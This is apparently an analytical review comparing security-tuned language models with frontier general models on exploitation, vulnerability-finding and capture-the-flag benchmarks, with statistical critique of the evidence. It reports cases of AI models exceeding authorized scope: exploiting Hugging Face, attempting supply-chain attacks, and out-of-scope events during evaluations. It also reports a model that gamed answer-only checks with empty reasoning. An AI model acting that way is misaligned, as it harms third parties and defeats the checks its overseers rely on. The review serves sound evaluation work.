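# Specialized security models versus frontier general models: the comparative evidence

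## What is compared and what makes a comparison fair

A specialized security model is a large language model with extra training on security material, such as vulnerability reports, or on security tasks, such as breaking into a practice machine. Cisco, Google and a number of smaller companies and university groups have built them. General models are trained for broad use, without separate security training, but they are also good at hacking. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. Anyone choosing between the two kinds needs to know whether the extra training gives a specialized model anything that a frontier model lacks. This is disputed, partly because many of the published tests come from companies that sell one of the two.

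Developers of specialist models almost always start from an existing general model, the parent model, and train it further. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco paper, cites commercial providers' restrictive guardrails and the lack of clean security data as reasons for building a specialist. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dream, cites customers whose data may not leave the premises, which rules out a model on someone else's servers. None of these reasons requires the specialist to beat a frontier model, but both papers compare theirs with larger models.

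### Three ways to make a specialist

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of general text. Continued pretraining repeats this process on security text. Kassianik and colleagues scraped 4 TiB of web material, filtered it down to 5.1 billion tokens and used nearly all of them to train Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Its score rose from 63.0% to 72.0% on a test of matching vulnerability records to the underlying type of weakness, just above the 70.9% of a Llama model nearly nine times the size. On SecBench, a broader security quiz, its score fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. *RedSage* (2026) used more text, 11.8 billion tokens, but more text is not always better. Ovadia and colleagues had a model rewrite a small expert-chosen collection into textbook chapters, questions and explanations,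 and training on the result beat training on a raw corpus about twice as large on nearly every test.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce worked examples, which can be questions with answers or whole transcripts of an agent at work, including each command and its output. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GLM 5.2, a general model, work on real vulnerabilities with a written procedure in its prompt. They kept the transcripts that ended in a verified solution and trained another general model, Qwen 3.5, on them. The resulting specialist, OpenAegis, largely follows the procedure without having it in the prompt.

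In reinforcement learning, the model is not given worked answers. It makes several attempts, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method suits security because a program can often check success. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second Cisco paper, describes the usual order of training, with supervised fine-tuning on about two million examples followed by reinforcement learning with five answers per prompt, each marked right or wrong. It also describes a usual problem with this method. Because the program checked only final answers, the model learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, until the team added a penalty for that. Most specialized models combine two or three of these methods.

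### Finding, exploiting, intruding

The simplest tests of finding flaws give a model short functions already labeled as vulnerable or harmless and count its correct verdicts. They also need to measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless samples that the model wrongly reports as vulnerable, because a model that flags everything will find every flaw. PrimeVul, a test of this kind, pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version.

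Larger tests use whole codebases. *CyberGym* (2025) draws 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects, and the agent must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. In the main setting, the agent is given a description of the flaw, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an online survey of these tests. The usual CyberGym score therefore measures how well an agent reproduces known flaws. Only the hardest setting withholds the description. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers finding, triggering and patching across 920 flaws.

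Exploiting a flaw means using it to do actual harm, such as running code without permission. *ExploitBench* (2026) treats triggering a flaw and exploiting it as fundamentally different tasks, and its results support this. Most of the publicly available models it tested triggered bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but none ran code of its own choosing. The largest test of this kind is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), written by academics with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent receives an input that triggers a real flaw and must capture a freshly generated secret string, which it can obtain only by running unauthorized code. Judge models then read the transcript to check whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 strings, but only 120 counted after this check. Capture-the-flag tasks also score a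 hidden string, but usually in purpose-built puzzles.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must chain many intrusion steps to reach a goal. MHBench has 40 such networks, each with 22 to 50 machines, and a trial succeeds if the agent captures at least one critical asset. Another measure is the share of all assets captured over repeated trials.

Much of the specialist literature uses multiple-choice quizzes and record-matching exercises, which measure what a model knows about security, and tests none of these three tasks. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover tool use or long agentic work.

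### Four differences besides the tuning

Suppose a specialist beats a general model. The tuning may be the cause, but the two usually differ in at least four other ways.

One factor in a fair comparison is the size and age of the model the specialist was built on. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited 54 flaws and its successor GPT-5.5 exploited 120, with the same harness and time limit. A specialist built on an old model can therefore score lower than a new general model even if its tuning worked.

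The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. On MHBench, Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of 40 networks with the best earlier harness and in 37 of 40 with Incalmo, a harness the testers had designed. ExploitGym paired each model with its recommended harness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also had an extra instruction file, so even that ranking compares models together with their setups. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), writing for the vendor Alias Robotics in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, warns that a specialist model tuned on transcripts from one harness can overfit to it, and cites experiments in which such models degraded sharply after small interface changes.

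Refusals include both a model declining a task it may be able to do and a provider blocking the request. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under access programmes for vetted researchers, which switch off the providers' filters. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times. GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times under these conditions but never with OpenAI's default filters on, which stopped it before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases. A specialist model trained not to refuse could therefore outscore a more capable general model. According to Mayoral-Vilches, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is mainly a change in access, similar to these programmes. Giving up early also lowers scores. Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7 exploits against 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and in the transcripts it often stopped after judging a flaw unexploitable.

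The last difference is the budget, in hours, money or tries. Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits with two hours and 204 with six, while Opus 4.6 stayed at about 15 after the first half hour. The number of tries matters as much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try (pass@1), 52.9% if any of five tries counted (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five. Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is therefore worthless, and security benchmarks do differ in how many tries they count.

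### The parent model as the yardstick

Only a specialist's base model shares its size, age and original training, so if the harness, filters and budget also match, any gap between the two comes from the tuning. *CyberFactory* provides a clean example. With the same harness and one hour per task, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym, while its base model, Qwen 3.5, solved 29.6%. On the same test, OpenAegis scored 6.4 points higher than Kimi K2.7, a larger general model. That gap is useful to a buyer, but it combines the effect of the tuning with every difference between Qwen and Kimi.

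Some comparisons between a specialized model and its "parent" don't isolate the effect of specialization. The smaller MiST model started from the raw version of Qwen3-8B, before Qwen's developers had trained it to follow instructions, but the results compare it with the finished Qwen3-8B. The 13.1-point gain therefore reflects the difference between two whole courses of later training. The larger MiST model did start from its finished parent, and it gained 8.6 points. Ovadia and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step reasoning mode in every model that had one, which may lower the parents' scores more than the specialists'.

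Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, can reverse the result of a comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a coding specialist, and its parent, Qwen3-32B, in the harness used to train the specialist. At each developer's recommended temperature, the specialist scored 34.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 23.9%. At temperature zero, the specialist scored 19.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 22.3%.

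Comparing a security model with its parent measures the effect of all the extra training, not just its security content. OpenAegis learned from transcripts of GLM 5.2, a stronger agent than OpenAegis's parent, so some of its gain may come from general skill at using tools. Isolating the effect of the security content would require a control model with the same amount of non-security training.

### How much of a gap is noise

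A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a different score. If two models solve shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

and a 95% interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic, sets out.

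Suppose a specialist solves 24 of 40 tasks (60%) and its parent model solves 18 (45%). Forty is a realistic number because Cybench, a widely used capture-the-flag benchmark, has 40 tasks. The gap is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +37. The specialist may be much better or slightly worse. With 1,000 tasks and the same rates, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the gap would be too large to plausibly be due to chance.

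Running 40 tasks five times each gives less information than running 200 different tasks once, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty. If a task is hard, all five attempts tend to fail. The standard correction multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. In Miller's worked example, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $\rho$ is one third, and the 200 attempts are equivalent to about 86 independent ones. Repeats are still useful because an unchanged agent's score can vary between runs, by 2.2 to 6.0 points in Bjarnason and colleagues' results.

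The same correction applies to different tasks from a common source. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that a score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Software tasks from one repository were far less alike, with a typical $\rho$ of 0.034. CyberGym has about eight flaws per project. If flaws in the same project are about as alike as those software tasks, CyberGym's error bars should be roughly a tenth wider than the simple formula gives, and somewhat wider still because some projects supply many more flaws than others.

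Paired results are better than two separate pass rates because, when both models attempt the same tasks, taking the difference task by task cancels out the difficulty they share. Suppose that in the invented example both models solve 16 tasks, only the specialist solves 8, only the parent solves 2, and neither solves 14. The gap is still 15 points, but the standard error falls from 11 to about 7.5, and the confidence interval barely excludes zero. Even this overstates the evidence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such approximations usually give error bars that are too small on benchmarks of under a few hundred items. An exact test on the ten tasks where the models disagree, split 8 to 2, gives a probability of 0.11 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. Few papers publish the task-by-task results needed for this analysis.

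### Contamination

Security benchmarks mostly reuse real, disclosed vulnerabilities. The public record of each one includes its entry in the CVE list (the standard catalogue of disclosed flaws), the patch, and often a blog post on how the bug works. Any of this may be in a model's training data, in which case the test partly measures recall.

Specialists run the greater risk of having trained on test material, because their makers seek out the kind of data the tests are drawn from. Ovadia and colleagues removed records that appear in their tests, then dropped any training sample that shared a run of thirteen words with a test. This process removed about 3.8% of their samples, and they acknowledge that paraphrases could remain. *CyberFactory* has a more serious problem. Its training tasks come partly from OSS-Fuzz, Google's public bug-hunting service, as do CyberGym's tasks, and the paper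 describes no step to remove the overlap. Some of the 28.5-point gain could come from familiarity with particular bugs. Comparing the model with its parent cannot rule this out, because the parent did not have the extra data.

General models are harder to check for prior exposure to a test, because outsiders cannot search the training data of most frontier models. A newer model's training data is also more likely to include published solutions, which gives it an advantage on old benchmarks. The best remedy is to test both models on flaws disclosed after their training data ends. Cisco's reasoning model scored 75.3% on an established record-matching test and 70.4% on one built the same way from recent entries, though the newer entries may simply be harder. Tests limited to recent flaws tend to be small. SCONE-Bench, which has agents attack copies of real financial contracts, contains 405 past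 exploits, but only 20 postdate the training data of the newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.5. The model exploited 13 of those 20 contracts, a rate of 65% with a standard error of 11 points.

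## Security variants tested against the general models they came from

OpenAI comes closest to a controlled comparison of frontier general models with their security variants. In 2026 it released four such variants: GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. It usually tests a variant and its parent with the same software. Because OpenAI sells both, it has less reason than a specialist startup to favor the specialized model, and it has published results in which the parent performs better. The comparison still isn't fully controlled, because the variants differ from their parents in which requests they accept as well as in capability, and at least one variant uses more computation per task.

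### Permission and skill

Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, handles the provider's filters separately from the model's trained tendency to refuse. Vetted users in the Blue tier get an ordinary general model with the filters off, while those in the Red tier get the Cyber models, which OpenAI has also trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models answered an internal set of requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the parent of GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. Nearly all of the parent's refusals therefore came from its training rather than its filters, and vetted access to it made little difference. These rates count the requests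 a model answers, whether or not the answers work.

ExploitGym showed the opposite pattern. The filters blocked the work, and GPT-5.5 mostly complied once they were off. Framing probably explains the difference, because a benchmark gives the agent a practice environment and an authorized target, while a bare request for an attack tool comes with no such assurance. Sol's results fit this explanation. With its filters off, it declined 98% of OpenAI's internal requests, yet it complied readily enough on ExploitBench to beat its own security variant.

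OpenAI has changed more with each release of its security variants. Mayoral-Vilches regards GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly a change in access, but what OpenAI called the full version, released in June 2026, also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. OpenAI explicitly trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to get better at finding unknown flaws and building exploit chains. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds a third aim for the latest model, which is to stay within the scope that researchers set.

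### How refusals distort a score

In an invented example, a general model can solve 60 of 100 exploitation tasks and a specialist can solve 45. Their abilities stay the same across three settings, but their scores change with the number of tasks refused or filtered. In the public setting, refusals and filters stop the general model on 40 tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, so it solves 36. The specialist declines 2 tasks and solves 44, which puts the weaker model eight points ahead. Under trusted access, the filters are gone and the general model declines only 10 tasks, so it leads 54 to 44. With every refusal removed, it leads 60 to 45.

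If refusals fall evenly across tasks, the measured score is

$$\text{score} = s\,(1-r)$$

where $s$ is the share of tasks the model could solve and $r$ is the share it refuses. The formula also works in reverse. If a specialist and its parent are equally able and the specialist never refuses, the parent's refusal rate must be one minus the ratio of their scores. That gives a quick check on any published gap: how often would the parent have to refuse for permission alone to explain it?

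Models tend to refuse the requests that look most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest. A model that refuses only tasks it would have failed doesn't lower its score by refusing, so dropping the refused tasks and scoring the rest doesn't help much. It is safer to report a range, counting every refusal as a failure at the low end and as a success at the high end. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks in ExploitGym, which gives it a range of 6% to 10% of the tasks.

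The three settings in the example all exist. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that, in public use, OpenAI limits its general model GPT-6 Astra to code review and patching and blocks requests for exploits. An exploitation benchmark run in that setting would mostly measure the filters. OpenAI says the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and it accepts that they can interfere with harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates across the frontier models that defenders use.

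Daybreak and the programmes that Wang and colleagues used are examples of trusted access. Government testers usually remove more safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and it warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. According to OpenAI, the institute switched off the cyber classifiers when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated networks. Switching off classifiers does not remove any reluctance trained into the model itself, so describing such a test as "safeguards off" can overstate what was removed.

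The right setting depends on the question. Public-setting scores are the relevant ones for a small company without vetted access, because a model that refuses its work is useless to it, however capable the model is. Testing whether security training adds skill requires removing refusals from both models, or at least counting them.

### ExploitGym and the GPT-5.5 pair

ExploitGym is the only exploitation test with scores for three of these pairs. The agent does not have to find the flaw, because it receives a description of it and an input that triggers it. It also gets the program's source code and build instructions, but not the patch. It attacks a remote copy of the program, which it can reset as often as it likes. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 are in Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

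For their main results, Wang and colleagues turned off standard defences such as memory address randomization. Success rates fell substantially when these defences were on. A high score therefore shows skill at one difficult step, under easier conditions than a real attacker would face.

OpenAI runs its own version of ExploitGym, and its scores are not directly comparable with the academics'. GPT-5.5's 120 exploits in the academic run come to 13.4% of the tasks, while TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI's figure for the same model is 25.95%. Counting every captured string would have raised the academic score only to 23.4%, so OpenAI must have changed more than the strictness of the judging. A likely explanation is that it allowed more time or more reasoning. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 models improve strongly on ExploitGym with more reasoning effort.

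On OpenAI's scale, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher than its parent model on three vulnerability benchmarks: 39.5% against 25.95% on ExploitGym, 85.6% against 81.8% on CyberGym, and 69.8% against 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro. If OpenAI ran every task once, the standard error is 2.2 points for the 13.6-point ExploitGym gap and 1.3 points for the 3.8-point CyberGym gap, so neither gap looks like chance.

These gains could come from greater skill or from fewer refusals. For refusals alone to explain the gap, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse about 34% of the tasks on ExploitGym but only 4% on CyberGym. GPT-5.5 had already solved most of CyberGym and had little room to improve there, so the larger gain on ExploitGym, where the work looks more like an attack, is weak evidence for the refusal explanation. A better measure is the share of GPT-5.5's failures that the specialist made up, net of any tasks it lost: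 21% on CyberGym, 18% on ExploitGym and 18% on SEC-bench Pro. Reproducing a crash, as in CyberGym, ought to trigger far fewer refusals than writing an exploit, as in ExploitGym, so such similar shares count somewhat against refusals as the whole explanation.

OpenAI still recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access, rather than the specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the starting point for most organizations, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*.

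### GPT-5.6-Cyber against GPT-5.6 Sol

Published accounts disagree on whether GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms Sol, the general model it came from, on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, while Sol's reported score is either 30.3% or 33.7%, depending on the account.

The higher figure almost certainly comes from a different run. Penligent, a security vendor, takes it from the table OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and says it came from a longer run configuration. OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to a new internal implementation in locked-down environments by the time it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on that version.

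GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older specialist, scored 39.5% in June. If 32.1% was enough to beat it in August, its score fell by more than seven points between the two versions of the test. Sol's 33.7% from the earlier setup is therefore not comparable with the newer specialist's 32.1%. The 30.3% figure is the better one to use because it agrees with OpenAI's own ranking.

With 898 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a lead of 1.8 points and a deficit of 1.6 are both well within noise. The tuning raised the share of sensitive requests that the model would complete from 2% to 95% but left its ExploitGym score about the same.

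OpenAI's other comparisons from August are mixed:

- On finding unknown flaws in current open-source projects and judging their severity, the specialist did better. OpenAI credits its specialized training. But this test asks for exploits with the greatest possible impact, and OpenAI ran Sol with its trained refusals still in place, so some of the gap may be permission.
- On finding flaws and writing them up, Sol did better. OpenAI thinks this is because the specialist sometimes produces shorter and less detailed reports.
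- On ExploitBench, with its usual limit of 300 turns, Sol did best and used fewer tokens. At 600 turns the gap narrowed.

The ExploitBench result is the most informative of these. Its tasks are harder than ExploitGym's, because more of V8's defences stay on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. The specialist refuses less than Sol, so refusals can't have held it back there. Its longer reasoning seems to have done so. OpenAI ran each model at its highest public reasoning level and found that the specialist tends to reason at greater length, which is a disadvantage when turns are limited and an advantage when the budget is loose. Some of the specialist's lead elsewhere may therefore have come from more expensive runs rather than greater skill. A comparison at equal cost per task would separate these two effects, and it would also be more useful to anyone paying to use the models.

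OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its own risk assessment. It rated both models High for cybersecurity capability, below its top level, Critical. It found that the specialist had improved on some tasks OpenAI had directly trained it for, but not by enough to change the rating.

### GPT-6 Cyber against GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, has the most complete set of results for comparison with the general model it came from. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive security skills, supplied the FrontierCyber result. The other three tests are OpenAI's own.

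| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: working exploits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Web flaws found without source code | 40.3% | 32.0% |
| FrontierCyber: challenges solved | 90 of 288 | 96 of 288 |
| Honeypot test: violations of authorized scope | 0.07% | 0% |

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, put a different number in its headline, a 51% improvement. That is the relative gain over GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym, from 32.1% to 48.5%. About 10 of those 16 points come from the newer parent, which outscored the old specialist before any security tuning. The tuning accounts for at most the remaining 6.1 points.

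How solid are the 6.1 points? Over 898 tasks the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.485\times0.515}{898}+\frac{0.424\times0.576}{898}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 10.7. The specialist would be ahead, by an amount that could be trivial or large. But OpenAI probably did not run each of the 898 tasks exactly once. With 898 tasks, 435 successes make 48.4% and 436 make 48.6%, and no whole number rounds to 48.5%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, or used a different number of tasks. With fewer than about 510 tasks the interval would include zero, unless a task-by-task comparison narrowed it. There is also a limit on how far the result generalizes, because V8 and the Linux kernel supply over two-fifths of ExploitGym's flaws.

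The gap could also arise because Astra refuses more tasks than GPT-6 Cyber. If the two models were equally skilled and GPT-6 Cyber never refused, Astra would need to refuse only one task in eight to score 42.4% instead of 48.5%. Counting each model's refusals would test this explanation.

The web test is new. Unlike in ExploitGym, the model sees a running web application from the outside, as most attackers do, and has to find the flaws itself. GPT-6 Cyber leads Astra by 8.3 points, its largest lead over Astra on any test. The test would need about 250 flaws for an unpaired interval around that lead to exclude zero. OpenAI trained the model and built the test, so the test may resemble the model's training more than an outsider's test would.

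ExploitBench can no longer show whether GPT-6 Cyber improves on Astra, because Astra already scores 100% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. Testing GPT-6 Cyber on similarly recent flaws would measure the effect of its tuning better than the original ExploitBench or ExploitGym, whose flaws have been public for longer.

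### FrontierCyber

Irregular built its *FrontierCyber* benchmark to avoid known answers. The targets are real phones, routers, databases and software services, with most of their normal defences in place and no planted flaws. Each challenge sets a goal, such as reading a protected file or running code on a server, and fixes the agent's starting position, tools and budget, but the agent chooses its own method. The agent proves success with a hidden value that appears only when it reaches the goal. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, but many require the agent to discover something that nobody has published.

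One drawback of this design is that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system and how closely researchers have already examined it, then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. The estimates are rough. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rates did not fall steadily as estimated difficulty rose from Easy to Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

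The other drawback is that real systems change. Vendors patch flaws, and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark and at the same time. Astra's score fell from 38% (86 of 226 challenges) in the earlier evaluation to 33% (96 of 288) in the later one because the set of challenges was different, not because Astra got worse.

On the later set GPT-6 Cyber solved 90, or 31.3%. The gap is 2.1 points in Astra's favour, and the unpaired standard error is

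$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3125\times0.6875}{288}+\frac{0.3333\times0.6667}{288}}\approx 0.039$$

or 3.9 points. The 95% interval for the effect of the tuning runs from about −10 to +6 points. Six challenges out of 288 are no evidence that Astra is better. Nor would a task-by-task comparison be likely to change this. Astra's lead would pass the usual 5% threshold only if GPT-6 Cyber had solved nothing that Astra missed, and that seldom happens with two models on open-ended tasks.

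The result is equally weak as evidence that the specialist has no advantage. A test of this size could easily miss a real lead of six points, as on ExploitGym. The two gaps differ by 8.2 points with a standard error of about 4.5, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

If the disagreement is real, the most likely explanation is that the two tests involve different tasks. In ExploitGym, the agent receives a flaw and must write an exploit for it, which is close to what OpenAI says it trains these models to do. In FrontierCyber, the agent must also decide where to look in an unfamiliar system, and general ability may matter more for that. Prior exposure could also matter, because ExploitGym uses published flaws, which a security model is more likely than its parent to have seen in training. The specialist's lead disappears on FrontierCyber, where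 many challenges have no published answer to remember.

Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber better than Astra at sustained multi-step work. It's hard to know how strong this evidence is. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own suite for such work, had ten scenarios when the company tested Astra, and Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them. If the finding comes from that suite, it rests on very few tasks. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat the FrontierCyber totals as a full comparison of the two models.

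Changing the model generation affects the score on this benchmark far more than the tuning does. On the earlier snapshot, Astra beat Sol by 23 points, with a standard error of 4. The upper end of the interval for the tuning effect is six points, about a quarter of that. Irregular evaluated Astra together with OpenAI, so it is an outside tester that depends on the developer for access. This is less of a worry than usual because both models come from the same developer.

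### Staying within authorized scope

A model that rarely refuses has one less safeguard, so it matters more whether it attacks only the systems it has permission to attack. OpenAI tests this with a honeypot version of ExploitGym, which uses bait to tempt the agent outside its assigned scope. The idea came from an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to noze, the evaluator METR had traced the problem to agents given an impossible task, and the honeypot measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its limits.

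GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope in 99.93% of cases without any special safety instruction, and in all cases with one. Its predecessor stayed within scope in 94.49%. OpenAI presents this as a large improvement, and the fall in violations from 5.51% to 0.07% is far too large to be chance. But Astra, the general model GPT-6 Cyber came from, had no violations, so the improvement may have come mostly from the new parent model rather than the security training.

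The difference between 0.07% and 0% may be a single case. One violation in about 1,400 cases rounds to 0.07%, and a model with no violations in 1,400 cases could still have a true rate of up to about 0.2%. The gap would be convincing only if OpenAI had run at least about 8,600 cases, because 0.07% would then mean six or more violations against none. The test therefore gives no good reason to think the tuning made the model less careful, though it could hardly detect a small change at rates this low.

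The test is also narrow. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI used a honeypot modelled on the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, so the model has practised on something close to the test. Astra's perfect score did not carry over to other tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that independent testers found scope violations, including attempted supply chain attacks. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, but the findings are not Socket's own.

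Agents have more ways to leave the permitted scope in an open environment than in a honeypot. In one of the UK institute's evaluations, agents had live internet access so they could download tools, and their prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems. OpenAI reports that reviewers identified 19 out-of-scope events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another lab. The evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise with clear written limits, which is roughly how a security team would use GPT-6 Cyber.

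## Fine-tuning experiments on exploitation and capture-the-flag tasks

OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its Cyber models, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training produced a given gain. This is easier to work out in experiments on open models, because anyone can download the original model and the researchers usually describe the training data and the harness. But most of these models are small, and researchers often compare them with old frontier models.

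### Cyber-Zero

Agents need machines to practise on, but organizers of capture-the-flag competitions usually shut theirs down afterwards. Thousands of writeups remain, in which competitors explain how they solved a challenge. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, August 2025) turned 6,188 writeups into training transcripts without running any of the challenges.

The method uses two copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open general model from March 2025, to simulate each challenge. One copy acts as the competitor and types commands, while the other acts as the computer and invents the output. Only the second copy sees the challenge's writeup and answer, and it can give a hint when the competitor gets stuck. The competitor is instructed to make mistakes on purpose so that the transcripts include dead ends and recoveries. The team kept transcripts that reached the right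 answer and agreed with the writeup, and 9,464 of these were short enough to train on.

The specialists were made by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 models, Alibaba's open general models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each specialist and the model it was trained from attempted the same 323 tasks once in EnIGMA+, a harness that provides a debugger and a decompiler and allows 40 turns. Of these, 91 are at high-school level (InterCode-CTF), 192 come from university competitions (NYU CTF Bench) and 40 come from professional competitions (Cybench). The team kept writeups from the competitions that supplied the test tasks out of the training data, a better precaution against contamination than those in many specialist papers.

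The 32B parent solved 71 tasks (22.0%) and the specialist solved 108 (33.4%). The gap is 11.5 points (standard error 3.5, 95% interval about 5 to 18), so the tuning clearly worked. The smaller models also improved, from 13.3% to 23.2% (8B) and from 20.1% to 29.1% (14B). The 8B specialist did about as well as the untuned 32B model, so on this test tuning helped roughly as much as a fourfold increase in size.

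At least some of the specialists' gain seems to come from learning to be competent agents rather than from learning security. The untuned parent models got stuck more often than the specialists, repeating the same command three times in a row. At 8B, this happened in 46.4% of the parent's completed runs and 19.2% of the specialist's. At 32B, the rates were 17.4% and 7.4%. The training transcripts also follow the format of the test harness, so the specialists, unlike their parents, had practised its commands.

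The main test used temperature zero, which can encourage this kind of repetition and could have lowered the parents' scores. But the advantage remained at a more common temperature of 0.6, where the 14B specialist solved 7.7% of the university tasks on a single try and its parent solved 2.0%.

*Cyber-Zero* also tests a model with agent training on something other than security, which is close to the control that most of these experiments lack. The model, SWE-agent-LM, is a Qwen2.5 model tuned on software-engineering transcripts. Its 32B version solved 12.7% of the tasks, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. The 7B version solved none. So training on just any agent transcripts doesn't produce the gain. This isn't a clean control, though, because Zhuo and colleagues found that the 7B model was failing to follow basic instructions, which suggests that it had overfitted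 to software engineering. A fairer control would use the same harness format with non-security tasks.

### CTF-Dojo

In the same month, the same team published a second experiment with the same parent models, harness and test tasks but different training data. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 658 old challenges as working environments, using files archived by pwn.college, a teaching platform at Arizona State University. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and another general model, Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the challenges in these environments. When a writeup was available, the team sometimes put it in the prompt as a hint and removed it from the transcript before training. The two models solved 274 challenges, and the team kept at most two transcripts for each, which gave a training set of only 486 transcripts.

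The 32B specialist solved 103 of 323 tasks (31.9%), five fewer than the Cyber-Zero model of the same size, which is a difference well within noise. It was trained on about a twentieth as many transcripts. It probably needed fewer because they were of higher quality. A real computer had checked every command in them, whereas a language model had guessed what the computer would do in Cyber-Zero's transcripts.

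The smaller models benefited less. The 8B and 14B specialists each gained 5.6 points, compared with 9.9 and 9.0 from Cyber-Zero's larger training set. In an unpaired comparison, the confidence interval for each 5.6-point gain just includes zero. With only 100 transcripts, the 14B model scored 19.8%, no better than the 20.1% it scored before fine-tuning. So a few hundred verified transcripts are enough to help a 32B model a good deal, but I would not assume the same for smaller ones.

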